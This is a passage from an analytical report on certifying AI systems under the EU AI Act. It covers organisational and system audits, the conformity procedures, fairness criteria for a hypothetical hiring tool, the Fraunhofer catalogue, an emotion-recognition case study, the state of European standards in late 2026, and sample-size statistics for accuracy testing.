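Jacobs and colleagues give the best argument for examining the organisation, starting with the limits of examining the system. A system that keeps learning may perform worse after the inspection, and an opaque one may behave unpredictably in situations the inspector did not test. In both cases, they argue, a one-off inspection of the product is inconclusive.

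One danger they mention is a skewed feedback loop, in which a system's own results distort the data it learns from. Suppose a hiring tool learns from the careers of people hired on its advice. If it wrongly gives older applicants low scores, few of them will be hired, and the tool will rarely receive evidence that it was wrong. An inspection at launch might find only a slight bias that grows later.

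In such a case, the provider's response to changes in the tool's behaviour protects applicants. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want the certifier to assess the provider's quality management system, including post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and evaluates information about the AI system in use. Since a firm can ignore its own written rules, the certifier also has to return to check whether staff follow them. But an auditor who examines only the organisation cannot tell whether the AI system complies, so Jacobs and colleagues conclude that examining both the organisation and the system must be mandatory.

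They work at the German accreditation body, which supervises certifiers, so it is unsurprising that they favour thorough assessment by certifiers. Their argument is still sound, although "inconclusive" applies mainly to inspections that a system passes. If an inspector finds that a hiring tool gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, the tool is non-compliant that day, however good the management. The argument is also stronger for learning systems than for opaque ones. Monitoring can detect a learning system getting worse, but it does not make an opaque system easier to understand, and only improves the chance that someone will notice a failure after it has happened.

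The experience of Autischer and colleagues supports the view that an examiner must look at the system and not only at documents. They rebuilt software that recognises emotions in people's faces, used in an art installation where a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They assessed the rebuilt software for reliability and fairness with Fraunhofer IAIS's catalogue for testing AI.

The first assessment showed that the data contained too little information about characteristics such as race and age to judge whether the software was fair. After obtaining better data and starting technical tests, Autischer and colleagues found further faults in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the software's performance. Once they had corrected these, the software met the catalogue's criteria in the two fields. They concluded that technical testing can reveal reliability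 problems that someone examining only the documents might miss.

The researchers assessed only one system, and it was their own work, so the study cannot show how often documents mislead an examiner. The tests also led them to correct their documentation and test procedures, which suggests that examining a system can improve its development process.

### What the AI Act's two procedures cover

The AI Act has two assessment procedures of its own, and both cover the organisation as well as the system. They differ mainly in who carries out the assessment and whether anyone checks again later.

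Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. It also verifies that its post-market monitoring is consistent with the documentation (Springlex, *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, 2024). This is nominally the mixed assessment that Heesen and colleagues recommended, except that the provider judges its own work and no outsider carries out follow-up checks.

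Annex VII describes assessment by a notified body. For the organisation, the provider submits the documentation of its quality management system, a description of how it keeps that system effective, and a list of all the AI systems covered, with technical documentation for each. The notified body then decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17.

Assessment of the AI system starts with the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body must have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its task. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical settings that determine its behaviour), but only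 after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider to make sure that it maintains and applies its quality management system. The provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems. The notified body can choose whether to test the systems again during these audits.

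Jacobs and colleagues say that Annex VII largely meets their criteria. But a notified body that finds the provider's own tests convincing need not run any itself. It then examines only documents and data, and the study by Autischer and colleagues suggests that this can miss faults. How often notified bodies run their own tests will depend heavily on how sceptical they are of providers' tests.

A planned standard, prEN 18285, might reduce the differences between them. The German engineering association VDE describes it as a framework for assessing both the technical documentation and the quality management system. The standard is meant to specify the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

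### Three versions of Article 43(3)

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the assessment follows the law on that product. Article 43(3) of the AI Act determines which parts of Annex VII the notified body must add. Lawmakers and the Commission have produced three versions of that provision, and in two of them the notified body could leave either the organisation or the system out of its assessment.

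The 2024 text, still on the European Commission's Article 43 page, added the points on technical documentation, access to data, tests and access to the model (4.3 to 4.5). It also added one paragraph of point 4.6, which requires a provider whose system fails because of its training data to retrain the system before applying again. It did not add point 3, on the quality management system, or point 5, on surveillance, so whether an outsider examined the organisation depended on the product law.

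In many cases, product law did not require an outside audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. A manufacturer can often combine module B, in which a notified body examines the product type, with module C, in which the manufacturer itself ensures that production conforms to that type. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this combination requires no such audit. Lawmakers had mostly not considered AI when they chose the procedures. A procedure that is good at finding faults in physical production may fail to detect a system that becomes more biased in use. The Commission's own guide to product rules advises lawmakers to choose the least burdensome procedure, but to take into account the type of product and the hazards involved. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the 2024 text neglected the second part of this advice.

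The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus added an assessment of the quality management system but deleted the sentence that applied the points on documentation, data and tests. The deletion would have made little difference where product law already required a notified body to examine the product. It would have mattered under module H, which relies on quality assurance alone and is an option for some boats and radio equipment. According to Jacobs and colleagues, nobody would have had to test or inspect the AI system itself under that module. They described this as the reverse of the earlier weakness. Such audits can fail, as they did when a French manufacturer filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body was auditing its quality system.

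The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments Parliament adopted to the proposal on 26 March 2026. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, a week after the article by Jacobs and colleagues. The regulation requires an assessment of the quality management system under Article 17 and applies points 3, 4.3 to 4.5, the retraining paragraph of point 4.6, and point 5. A notified body must now examine both the organisation and the system, and carry out periodic audits.

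In a recital, the European Union describes the change as a "technical correction" that brings the assessment into line with the provider's other duties. This understates the amendment, which closes a gap in the old law and avoids the one in the proposal. To limit the extra work, it allows manufacturers to include the AI requirements in the quality management system they already run under product law.

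Read literally, the new wording might not let a notified body retest the AI in a medical device. Point 5 allows the body to retest AI systems that have received a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Notified bodies issue this certificate under another paragraph of point 4.6, which the amended Article 43(3) does not apply to regulated products. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this gap, and a court would probably interpret the wording to avoid it, but a manufacturer could use it to argue against a retest.

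Article 43(3) guarantees that an outsider examines both the organisation and the system only if the manufacturer uses a notified body. Some manufacturers, and providers of biometric systems, may be able to do without one once they can apply the right standards, and the Act does not require one for recruitment and the other listed uses. In those cases, no outsider has to check either before the product goes on sale.

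### A hiring tool with four possible outcomes

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score. In this example, the system is good if equally qualified men and women have the same chance of a high score. The process is good if the company has a proper procedure for finding and preventing discrimination and its staff followed it when they built the tool. The table shows what competent examiners would decide in each of the four possible combinations.

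| Process | System | System certificate | Process certificate | Management-system certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Good | Bad | Refused if the tests cover the fault | Granted | Granted |
| Bad | Good | Granted | Refused | Refused if the auditor looks at this tool |
| Bad | Bad | Refused if the tests cover the fault | Refused | Refused if the auditor looks at this tool |

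If both are good, there is no failure to detect. The company can obtain all three certificates, and none of them misleads the employer.

A good process can still produce a bad system. Suppose the staff compared the scores of men and women before the launch, found no difference and recorded the result, but hardly anyone in their test data had taken a career break. The tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their CVs, so it disadvantages women who return to work after parental leave. Neither the process auditor nor the auditor of the management system would have a reason to refuse a certificate, because the procedure was sensible and the records were complete. An examiner of the system could discover the fault by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap, but would miss it if they reused the company's test data. The good process still has some value, because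 it makes complaints from applicants more likely to reach someone who can have the tool corrected.

A company with a bad process can still produce a good system if it is lucky or has one very good engineer. In this case, the engineer chose suitable data and tested the tool carefully, but she wrote nothing down, and nobody is responsible for complaints. A system examiner would rightly grant a certificate, while a process auditor would refuse one even though no applicant has been harmed so far. The refusal is still useful to an employer that plans to use the tool for years. If the engineer leaves and her successor retrains the tool on another client's data, the company will have no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

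The auditor of the management system might miss this failure. In a large company with good rules, a single team may ignore them, and an auditor who samples a few projects may never examine that team's work. A process auditor would not have this problem, because the process certificate covers the development of this particular tool.

If both the tool and its development process are bad, the system examiner can show that applicants with career breaks receive lower scores, but may not be able to explain how the fault got into the product. The process auditor can show that nobody looked for discrimination, but cannot tell whether anyone was treated unfairly. The company needs both findings to repair the tool and avoid repeating the mistake in the next one.

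Under the AI Act, the company itself makes all these judgements about a hiring tool. In the career-break case, its staff would probably rely on the same test data that misled them the first time and conclude in good faith that the tool complies. A company with a bad process would have to admit this in its own assessment, and staff who never wrote a procedure are not the people most likely to notice that it is missing.

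An employer that wants an outside opinion can make a voluntary certificate a condition of the purchase. If it can get only one, it should usually ask for a system certificate that names recruitment as the use and states which groups the examiner compared, because the harm to applicants comes from the scores. If the tool keeps learning, or the vendor retrains it every few months, adding a process certificate is probably worth the extra cost. If the vendor has only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the employer could at least ask for the results of the vendor's own discrimination tests, which a company with a working management system should be able to produce.

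## Turning principles into audit criteria

An auditor cannot judge whether a hiring tool is "fair" until someone has decided which applicants to compare, what to measure and how big a difference to allow. Writing down those decisions turns "fair" into an audit criterion, a requirement precise enough for an auditor to decide from evidence whether the tool meets it. The published lists and catalogues help with some of these decisions, but most leave the size of the allowed difference for someone else to decide.

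### Minimum criteria and "certification plus"

In a 2020 white paper, Heesen and colleagues proposed six minimum criteria, including fairness, transparency and privacy, for every system a certifier examines. These criteria are meant to prevent obvious and immediate dangers. A maker that wants to go further can aim for "certification plus", which adds four voluntary criteria.

Open interfaces let other companies' software work with the system. Heesen and colleagues include them because a successful product that works with nothing else can drive competitors out of the market and leave people without a choice. For usability, besides convenient menus, the examiner looks at whether the system makes work easier and leaves people room to decide and learn, and whether future users had a say in the design. For sustainability, the system should use few resources and contribute to the United Nations'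 development goals. Finally, the maker should mark the limits of what the system can do, and the system should be able to call in a person when a case is legally or ethically difficult.

Surprisingly, marking a system's limits is treated as optional. A hiring tool trained only on the CVs of office workers should give a warning if it scores a welder. The AI Act has since made something similar compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers must describe the limits of the system's performance in the instructions for use and design the system so that people can oversee it.

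Even the minimum criteria are not yet specific enough to use as tests. The fairness criterion rules out discrimination, which the white paper's appendix defines as treating equals unequally, or unequals equally, without an objective reason. A judge could work with that definition, but a tester would first need to know who counts as equal, such as whether an applicant with ten years' experience and a two-year career break is equal to one with the same experience and no break. The safety criterion has the same problem because it requires that a system never pose an "unacceptable" risk.

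Heesen and colleagues want systems to meet these minimum criteria wherever possible, but they allow a maker to depart from one if it gives reasons and weighs the interests involved. A company with trade secrets to protect might disclose that it uses AI without disclosing how the AI works. How much transparency is enough also depends on who needs it, because the technician who supervises a system needs details that would not help an applicant. The depth of the examination depends on how critical the use is. Documents may be enough for a harmless use, but a more critical one calls for independent tests.

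All this tells an auditor where to look. It does not say what result a system needs in order to pass.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue, step by step

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) go much further in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of the catalogue that Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2021. They wrote it for developers who want to build trustworthy systems and auditors who examine them. They point out that the right quality criteria depend heavily on the use, so software for analysing job applications needs different criteria from software that checks car bodies for defects. The catalogue therefore gives users a procedure for setting their own limits. The CV-scoring tool from the previous section can show how the procedure works, with invented figures.

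The assessor begins with a profile of what the application does, where people will use it and how it is built. The catalogue distinguishes the AI component, which contains the trained model, from its embedding, the surrounding software that passes data in and out and can catch the model's failures. The assessor judges the two together in their intended use. An applicant's low score may do little harm if recruiters see it beside the full CV, but a lot if the software hides everyone who scores below 60. The catalogue leaves out code quality and hardware security, which are not specific to AI. It also leaves out how several AI components interact, which is a bigger gap now than in 2021 because many products pass work from one model to another.

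Next, the assessor rates how much protection people need in each of six dimensions, based on the harm a failure could cause. For the hiring tool, fairness would surely get a high rating, and so probably would data protection, since CVs contain many personal details. Safety and security might get a low rating because a wrong score injures nobody, though an assessor who worries about applicants hiding instructions to the software in their CVs could reasonably rate it higher. A dimension with a low rating gets little further examination, so these ratings determine how much work follows.

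The assessor then divides each remaining dimension into risk areas, which group risks that similar measures can reduce. The table describes the 19 risk areas in simplified terms and adds an example for the hiring tool.

| Dimension | Risk areas | What could go wrong with a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Discrimination learned in development; changes over time | It marks down people with career breaks |
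| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and AI; information for users and those affected | Recruiters accept every ranking without reading the CVs |
| Transparency | Explanations for users and those affected; explanations for experts; records for auditors; changes over time | A rejected applicant cannot find out why |
| Reliability | Errors on ordinary inputs; disturbed or manipulated inputs; inputs outside the system's field; estimates of uncertainty; changes over time | An unusual page layout lowers the score |
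| Safety and security | Injury or damage; falsified data and outages; changes over time | An intruder alters the scores |
| Data protection | Personal data; business secrets; changes over time | The tool reveals one applicant's details to another |

For each risk area, the assessor describes the risk in the tool's particular use, states an objective and sets criteria for deciding whether the tool achieves it. Every criterion in the catalogue has a code. FN-R-CD-CR-01, for example, is the first criterion for changes over time in the fairness dimension. Auditors can use these codes to trace each claim in the documentation to the evidence for it.

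Suppose the maker of the hiring tool tests it on data from 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. The maker's criterion is that the share of women who get a high score may be at most five percentage points below the share of men. In the test, 610 men and 540 women get a high score. The gap is seven points, so the tool fails.

An auditor can now decide whether the tool is "fair", but every part of the criterion was a choice. If the maker counts everyone past recruiters invited to an interview as qualified, the tool may pass only because the test reproduces those recruiters' prejudices. The maker compared men with women, so it would miss a problem that affects only women over 50. The same tool would have passed if the limit had been ten points.

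After setting the criteria, the developer documents its measures, which the catalogue sorts into data, AI component, embedding and operation. The maker of the hiring tool might add CVs with career breaks to the training data, change how it trains the model, show recruiters which passage lowered a score, and compare the scores of men and women every month. The documentation covers the risks first, then the criteria, then the measures and test results meant to show that the tool meets those criteria. The order matters because a developer that writes its criterion after seeing the results can choose a limit that its product meets.

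The assessor then judges the remaining risk, first in each risk area and then for the dimension as a whole. For example, the hiring tool might meet its target for men and women, but the test data might include only twelve applicants with disabilities, too few to show how well the tool works for them. The assessor has to decide whether that uncertainty is tolerable.

Finally, the assessor weighs conflicts between dimensions. The tool's maker needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether the tool disadvantages a particular group, but for data protection the maker should collect as little personal data as possible. A detailed explanation helps a rejected applicant, but it may also reveal business secrets or show later applicants how to trick the software. No formula settles such conflicts, so the assessor has to make a judgement and should justify it in writing.

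An auditor can use the finished documentation to check fairly objectively whether the tool meets its targets. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same seven-point gap. It is much harder to judge whether five points was a suitable limit. Poretschkin and colleagues have an expert assess whether the documentation is plausible, complete and appropriate, and two experts can disagree about what is appropriate. The catalogue makes such disagreement visible because the limit and the reasons for it are written down, which is a considerable advance on a certificate that simply calls a system fair.

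### Grades instead of a pass

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, proposed a different method. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group. Heesen and colleagues wrote that companies could draw on the group's work for voluntary codes. In 2022, VDE published VDE SPEC 90012, a specification based on the method.

The method is called VCIO, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as fairness is too broad to check, so the assessor breaks it into criteria. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the system or its provider, and each indicator has observables, which are the possible answers ranked from best to worst. For the hiring tool, one criterion might be that the provider looks for discrimination, and one indicator might be whether the provider compares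 scores between groups. The observables could range from "an outside body compares them every year" through "the provider compared them once, before launch" to "nobody has compared them".

The assessor combines the answers into a grade for each value. The grades run from A to G, like those on the EU's energy label for fridges, so a hiring tool might get a B for transparency and a D for fairness. Buyers and lawmakers decide which grade a particular use requires.

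Grades give a buyer more information than a pass does. An employer comparing four vendors that all passed, for example, could use grades to tell them apart. Under the five-point criterion, a tool with a gap of 4.9 points passes and one with a gap of 5.1 fails, although the difference is trivial. A maker that has passed also has no reason to improve further.

But the method still relies on thresholds, because every boundary between two grades is one, and the employer still has to decide whether a D for fairness is good enough. Someone must also decide how much each indicator counts towards the grade, which is easy to overlook when the label shows a single letter. In the example above, the observables describe what the provider does, not how the tool treats people. A provider that commissions a test every year would earn the best answer even if the tests kept finding discrimination. An assessor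 can avoid this by adding an indicator for the test results, and a buyer should check that there is one.

Grades therefore suit voluntary labels and product comparisons. They are less suitable on their own where the law forbids the sale of non-compliant systems, because an authority then needs a yes-or-no decision.

### Certifying software that recognises emotions

Autischer and colleagues applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the emotion recognition software from the art installation mentioned in the previous section. Their study shows more clearly than most where the limits come from.

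The researchers had earlier assessed the original software, EmoPy. Its developers no longer maintained it, so the researchers could list its faults but not correct them. They therefore rebuilt it for the 2026 study. The software classifies photographs of faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

Fairness and reliability received a medium rating in the protection analysis. Other dimensions did too, but the researchers left them out for lack of time. The researchers increased the network's size from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000, added a third collection of photographs, and trained the network on images altered to imitate bad lighting, blur and head coverings. The table compares the two versions.

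| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (1.39 means no preference among the four emotions) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers for women and men | Not reported | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Correct answers by race | Not reported | Caucasian nearly 70%, Asian 67%, African-American 62% |
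| Correct answers for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 45.6% |

The improvement is probably real, but the accuracy figures make its size look more certain than it is. The figures come from different sets of photographs, and the researchers had also halved the number of "calm" faces. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same images.

The researchers drew their main finding about documents from the confidence figures. The original software's accuracy seemed tolerable, but tests showed that its confidence in its chosen answer was barely higher than in the other three. With four options, guessing would give a confidence of 25 per cent. The researchers concluded that the software was not dependable and counted the rise in confidence to 78.7 per cent as a gain in reliability.

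That conclusion is questionable. A confidence figure is useful if it matches how often the software is right. The original was much too cautious, since it was right 54 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent confident. If the 78.7 per cent is an average over all test images, the improved version is about ten points too confident. This error is smaller but more dangerous, because people are more likely to trust a wrong answer that comes with high confidence. The catalogue has a risk area for unrealistic estimates of uncertainty. A criterion that required confidence to match accuracy, instead of rewarding high confidence, would have exposed the problem.

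The researchers also set the limits themselves. They required at least 60 per cent correct answers, and the improved software passed with 68.2 per cent. They did not base the 60 per cent limit on the harm a wrong answer could do, and the software would have failed with a limit of 70 per cent. On blurred images it scored 54.9 per cent, which they accepted because the operator of an installation can control the camera. For fairness, they accepted the largest gap between racial groups, which was 7.85 percentage points, without saying what gap would have been too large.

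The researchers also reported that the gaps were within acceptable bounds in every category tested. That is hard to reconcile with the result for people aged 70 and over, which was more than 22 points below those for younger groups. The researchers had found no more photographs of older people, and they argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. This decision is sensible for an art installation, but it also shows that a developer that knows its own product can explain away an inconvenient number, and that whether a gap is acceptable depends heavily on the stated use.

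The researchers obtained the data on race, age and sex with FairFace, another AI system, which estimates these characteristics from a face. Part of the fairness assessment therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

As the researchers acknowledge, no outsider checked their self-certification. They examined only two of the six dimensions, so the result does not show that the software is trustworthy overall. The tests measured whether the software agreed with the labels on photographs, not whether the people in them were angry or afraid. Software that meets the criteria could still be illegal to use in a classroom, because the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

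The catalogue worked well as a development method, and using it produced much of the documentation. It will be less useful to companies with old products that nobody can modify, since they can only learn whether the product passes.

### Who should set the limit

The developer is the obvious candidate to set the thresholds because it knows the product best. The AI Act largely takes this route. Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that are appropriate to the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Fixing the threshold in advance stops the provider from setting it to fit the test results, but the provider can still choose an easy one, especially if it already has a good idea of how the system will perform.

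A certifier has less interest in the product's success than the developer does, and can compare the product with others it has examined. But if each certifier sets its own limits, a developer can choose the most lenient one, and buyers cannot compare the certificates. At a minimum, a certifier should print the result, the limit and the name of whoever chose the limit on the certificate. An employer would learn far more from "The gap between men and women was four points; the developer set a limit of five" than from "fair".

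Legislators have the best claim to decide how much unequal treatment a society accepts. But their laws have to cover credit scores, exam software and border controls for many years, so they tend to use words like "appropriate" and leave others to set the numerical limit. Heesen and colleagues suggested a compromise for more critical systems. A public body could set the examination criteria, and a state-appointed expert panel could regularly check whether new technology has opened gaps, so that test catalogues can be adjusted.

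That leaves the standards bodies, on which European product law usually relies. It would be convenient if an AI standard set the permitted error rate, as the lift standard sets the speed that triggers the safety brakes.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard cannot turn principles into audit criteria, because the committee that writes it cannot know what each use requires or how each system will be deployed. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in software that flags forbidden posts would be unacceptable in software that detects disease. The records that a shop's chatbot keeps would not be enough to investigate police software. The AI is also usually just one part of a larger system of machines, staff and working routines. For example, software that predicts equipment failures has little direct effect, so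 the danger depends on how technicians respond to its warnings and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it.

One proposal has two layers of standards. General standards would describe test methods, the provider's duties and the form of the evidence. Supplementary standards for particular fields, called profiles, would add the limits. For example, a general standard might describe how to test whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. A profile for software that helps decide which patients to treat first could then specify how many serious cases it must detect, how many false alarms it may raise, and for which groups of patients its confidence must be accurate. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would need only one set of tools.

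The argument is convincing for error rates, but a general standard could still include some numbers, such as a minimum amount of test data, whatever the field. Bisconti and Galisai themselves suggest that general standards could require providers to report the uncertainty of safety-related results. They also want standards to address the slight differences in many AI systems' answers from one run to the next. If the hiring tool's gap is 4.8 points in one run and 5.3 in the next, the criterion has to specify how much variation is permitted and which result counts.

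The proposal works best in fields that already have a safety tradition, such as medicine and railways, where a profile can start from established practice. There is much less to start from in recruitment or credit scoring, where people disagree about both what fair treatment means and how much of it to require. The AI Act also lets providers assess themselves for these uses, so in most of the fields with the least guidance on limits, no outsider has to approve the limit.

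Bisconti and Galisai also warn that an assessor would need to understand both layers, and that the authority for the field and the authority for digital technology could each assume the other was responsible. Where nobody yet knows a suitable limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring. The maker of a hiring tool might begin with one employer whose recruiters read every CV themselves, and compare their decisions with the tool's scores. Staged release is a reasonable substitute for a limit, provided someone decides beforehand which results would stop it.

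### The European standards in December 2026

The general layer is far from complete. Of the standards the Commission requested, only EN 18286, on quality management, appears to have been published and cited in the Official Journal by early December 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it three months later in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

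CEN-CENELEC's standard EN 18286 does little to set limits. It covers the provider's organisation, so an auditor cannot learn from it how large a gap between men and women is permissible. The standards that might at least settle how to measure such things, including those on data, bias, accuracy and robustness, are among the missing ones.

The standards bodies have tried to speed up. In October 2025, they adopted an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to have a small group of experts already active in the joint AI committee, JTC 21, finish six of the most delayed drafts. A presentation published by the Council of the EU also lists August 2026 as a revised deadline for the requested standards, but only EN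 18286 met it.

The Commission also reviews each standard after publication, before citing it. If the remaining standards appeared by the end of December and also waited three months for citation, providers could use them as harmonised standards from around the end of March 2027, eight months before the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply. Any further delay would leave companies less time to adapt their products to them.

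Until then, auditors will have to keep using tools such as the Fraunhofer catalogue. Autischer and colleagues consider it useful preparation but stress that it is not a harmonised standard and cannot replace the conformity assessment the Act requires.

### Standards bodies and questions of value

A more fundamental objection to leaving limits to standards bodies is that some limits are questions of justice, such as how much more often a hiring tool may reject qualified women than qualified men. How fast a lift may fall before the brakes engage is mainly a question for engineers, but expertise in software does not qualify anyone to settle the hiring question for everybody else. National standards bodies, not parliaments, vote on European standards. Companies can also afford to send experts to years of meetings more easily than the people their products affect.

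Defenders of the system can answer that the legislature has already made the basic decisions by choosing which uses are high-risk and what providers must achieve, and that the standards only supply ways of achieving it. Bisconti and Galisai add that without standards, every provider would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and every assessor would have to judge how strong that proof was. They also describe two checks on the committees: an annex in each standard that links its clauses to the provisions of the law, and a review of those links by independent consultants appointed by the Commission.

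Groups that represent the public do take part. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counts 17 organisations that can comment on JTC 21's drafts as partners or liaison members, including the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Council presentation mentions a task group meant to make participation easier.

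These answers address only part of the objection. A right to comment is weaker than a vote, and the legislature left the basic decision about limits open when it wrote "appropriate". The consultants can check whether a standard covers what the law requires, but the law contains no number to compare it with.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out how the committees reach their decisions. A European Ombudsman document records that a complainant writing a report on AI standardisation questioned the Commission in December 2024 and January 2025, partly about the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would let the public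 see who argued for which requirement, but would not give them a say.

Still, if a committee avoids a question of value by setting no limit, the AI Act leaves the question to the provider, not to parliament. The provider has the strongest interest in the answer and discusses it with the fewest people. Even an unrepresentative committee has advantages over the provider, because it has to reach a consensus and publish the result. The objection is therefore a better argument for having public authorities set a few important limits than for doing without standards.

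The Act allows the Commission to do this through common specifications, which it may adopt under certain conditions if the standards are missing or do not adequately protect fundamental rights. These give the same presumption of conformity as the standards. The Commission could use them to set limits for recruitment or credit scoring after consulting equality bodies and the people affected. It would then have to defend a particular number in public, which may be one reason it has so far preferred to wait for the standards.

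## Evidence for accuracy and robustness

To attest that a system works reliably, an auditor needs a stated domain of use, test cases that the developer did not use to train or tune the system, a measure of error, a threshold and a confidence level. A buyer who does not know all five can conclude very little from a figure such as "99 per cent accurate".

The testing company TÜV Austria and the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz have worked on this problem since 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder et al., 2021) presents their first audit catalogue, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes a much extended version.

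### The domain of use and the test cases

One example in the 2025 paper is software that checks the paint on metal parts for scratches. Its developer has to describe the domain in three steps: how and where the parts are made and photographed, the technical conditions, such as part size and camera resolution, and how to draw a random sample of cases.

How the tester chose the sample is easy to overlook, but nobody can interpret an accuracy figure without knowing it. Suppose software inspects factory parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and the rest red. In a random sample from production, the software can reach 80 per cent accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. In a sample with equal numbers of both colours, it can reach 80 per cent only if it judges at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly. Both samples are legitimate. The factory can use the random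 one to estimate how many errors it will see in a day, while the balanced one is better for exposing a weakness with red parts.

Because the description is in words, people will interpret it slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest using the interpretation of an "average informed user", similar to the average consumer in product liability cases. This should work well for paint and cameras, but probably less well for a domain such as "job applications in Europe".

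The test cases must also be new to the system. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper from the same Austrian group, want testers to draw them at random after training has finished. They reject a fixed data set for certification. Once the right to sell a product depends on such a set, they argue, nobody can rule out that information about it reaches the developers. Even if the certifier kept the set secret, each result it reported would give the developer a hint about its contents. Fresh samples take more work, since someone has to photograph new parts and an expert has to judge them for every test.

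Nessler and colleagues also criticised the draft AI Act for asking for representative data without mentioning random sampling. The final Act did not settle the matter. Schweighofer and colleagues note that "representative" still has no exact definition for data of this kind.

The measure of error has to fit the task. If one part in a hundred has a scratch, inspection software that approves every part is 99 per cent accurate but finds no scratches. The auditor should therefore count missed scratches and false alarms separately. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend using as many different measures as possible, because a developer who optimises for one may neglect the others.

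### How many cases are enough

Suppose the threshold, however the parties have chosen it, is an error rate below 1 per cent. The auditor tests a number of randomly drawn parts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the software would judge each part correctly with a probability of 0.99, and *n* parts in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs enough parts to push this probability down to 5 per cent:

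0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 cases without an error. Inspectors of manufactured goods use the same number (Process Excellence Network, *Pocket Stats, part 3*). For an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives 29,956 cases. Quality Digest (2017) describes a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error.

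Each error found in testing raises the number of cases needed to show that the error rate is below a given limit. Five errors in 500 cases give a measured rate of 1 per cent, but the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 2.1 per cent, so the auditor can't attest even to a rate below 2 per cent. The table gives the number of cases needed to show a rate below 1 per cent.

| Errors found | Cases needed |
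|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a required accuracy of 90 per cent. A system that gets 94 of 100 cases right does not pass, because a system with an accuracy of only 90 per cent would do at least as well about 12 per cent of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right has the same measured accuracy but passes, because a 90 per cent accurate system would do at least that well only about 3 per cent of the time.

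The confidence level limits the risk that buyers get a bad system, but a good system can still fail the test. Software with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without an error. If the auditor tests 1,049 cases and allows five errors, the software's chance of passing rises to 57 per cent. A developer with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

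Repeated attempts weaken the protection a test gives. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, so if its developer can keep requesting fresh tests, it will more likely than not pass within fourteen attempts. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the developer made.

A similar problem arises when the auditor tests many requirements at once. Schweighofer and colleagues want to limit the risk of even one false pass across all the tests. The simplest way is to divide the permitted 5 per cent by the number of tests. With ten requirements, each test would then need 528 cases without an error instead of 299. This is stricter than necessary if the system has to pass every test, because even without the correction, a system that violates one requirement has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for it. The correction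 is essential if passing one of several attempts is enough.

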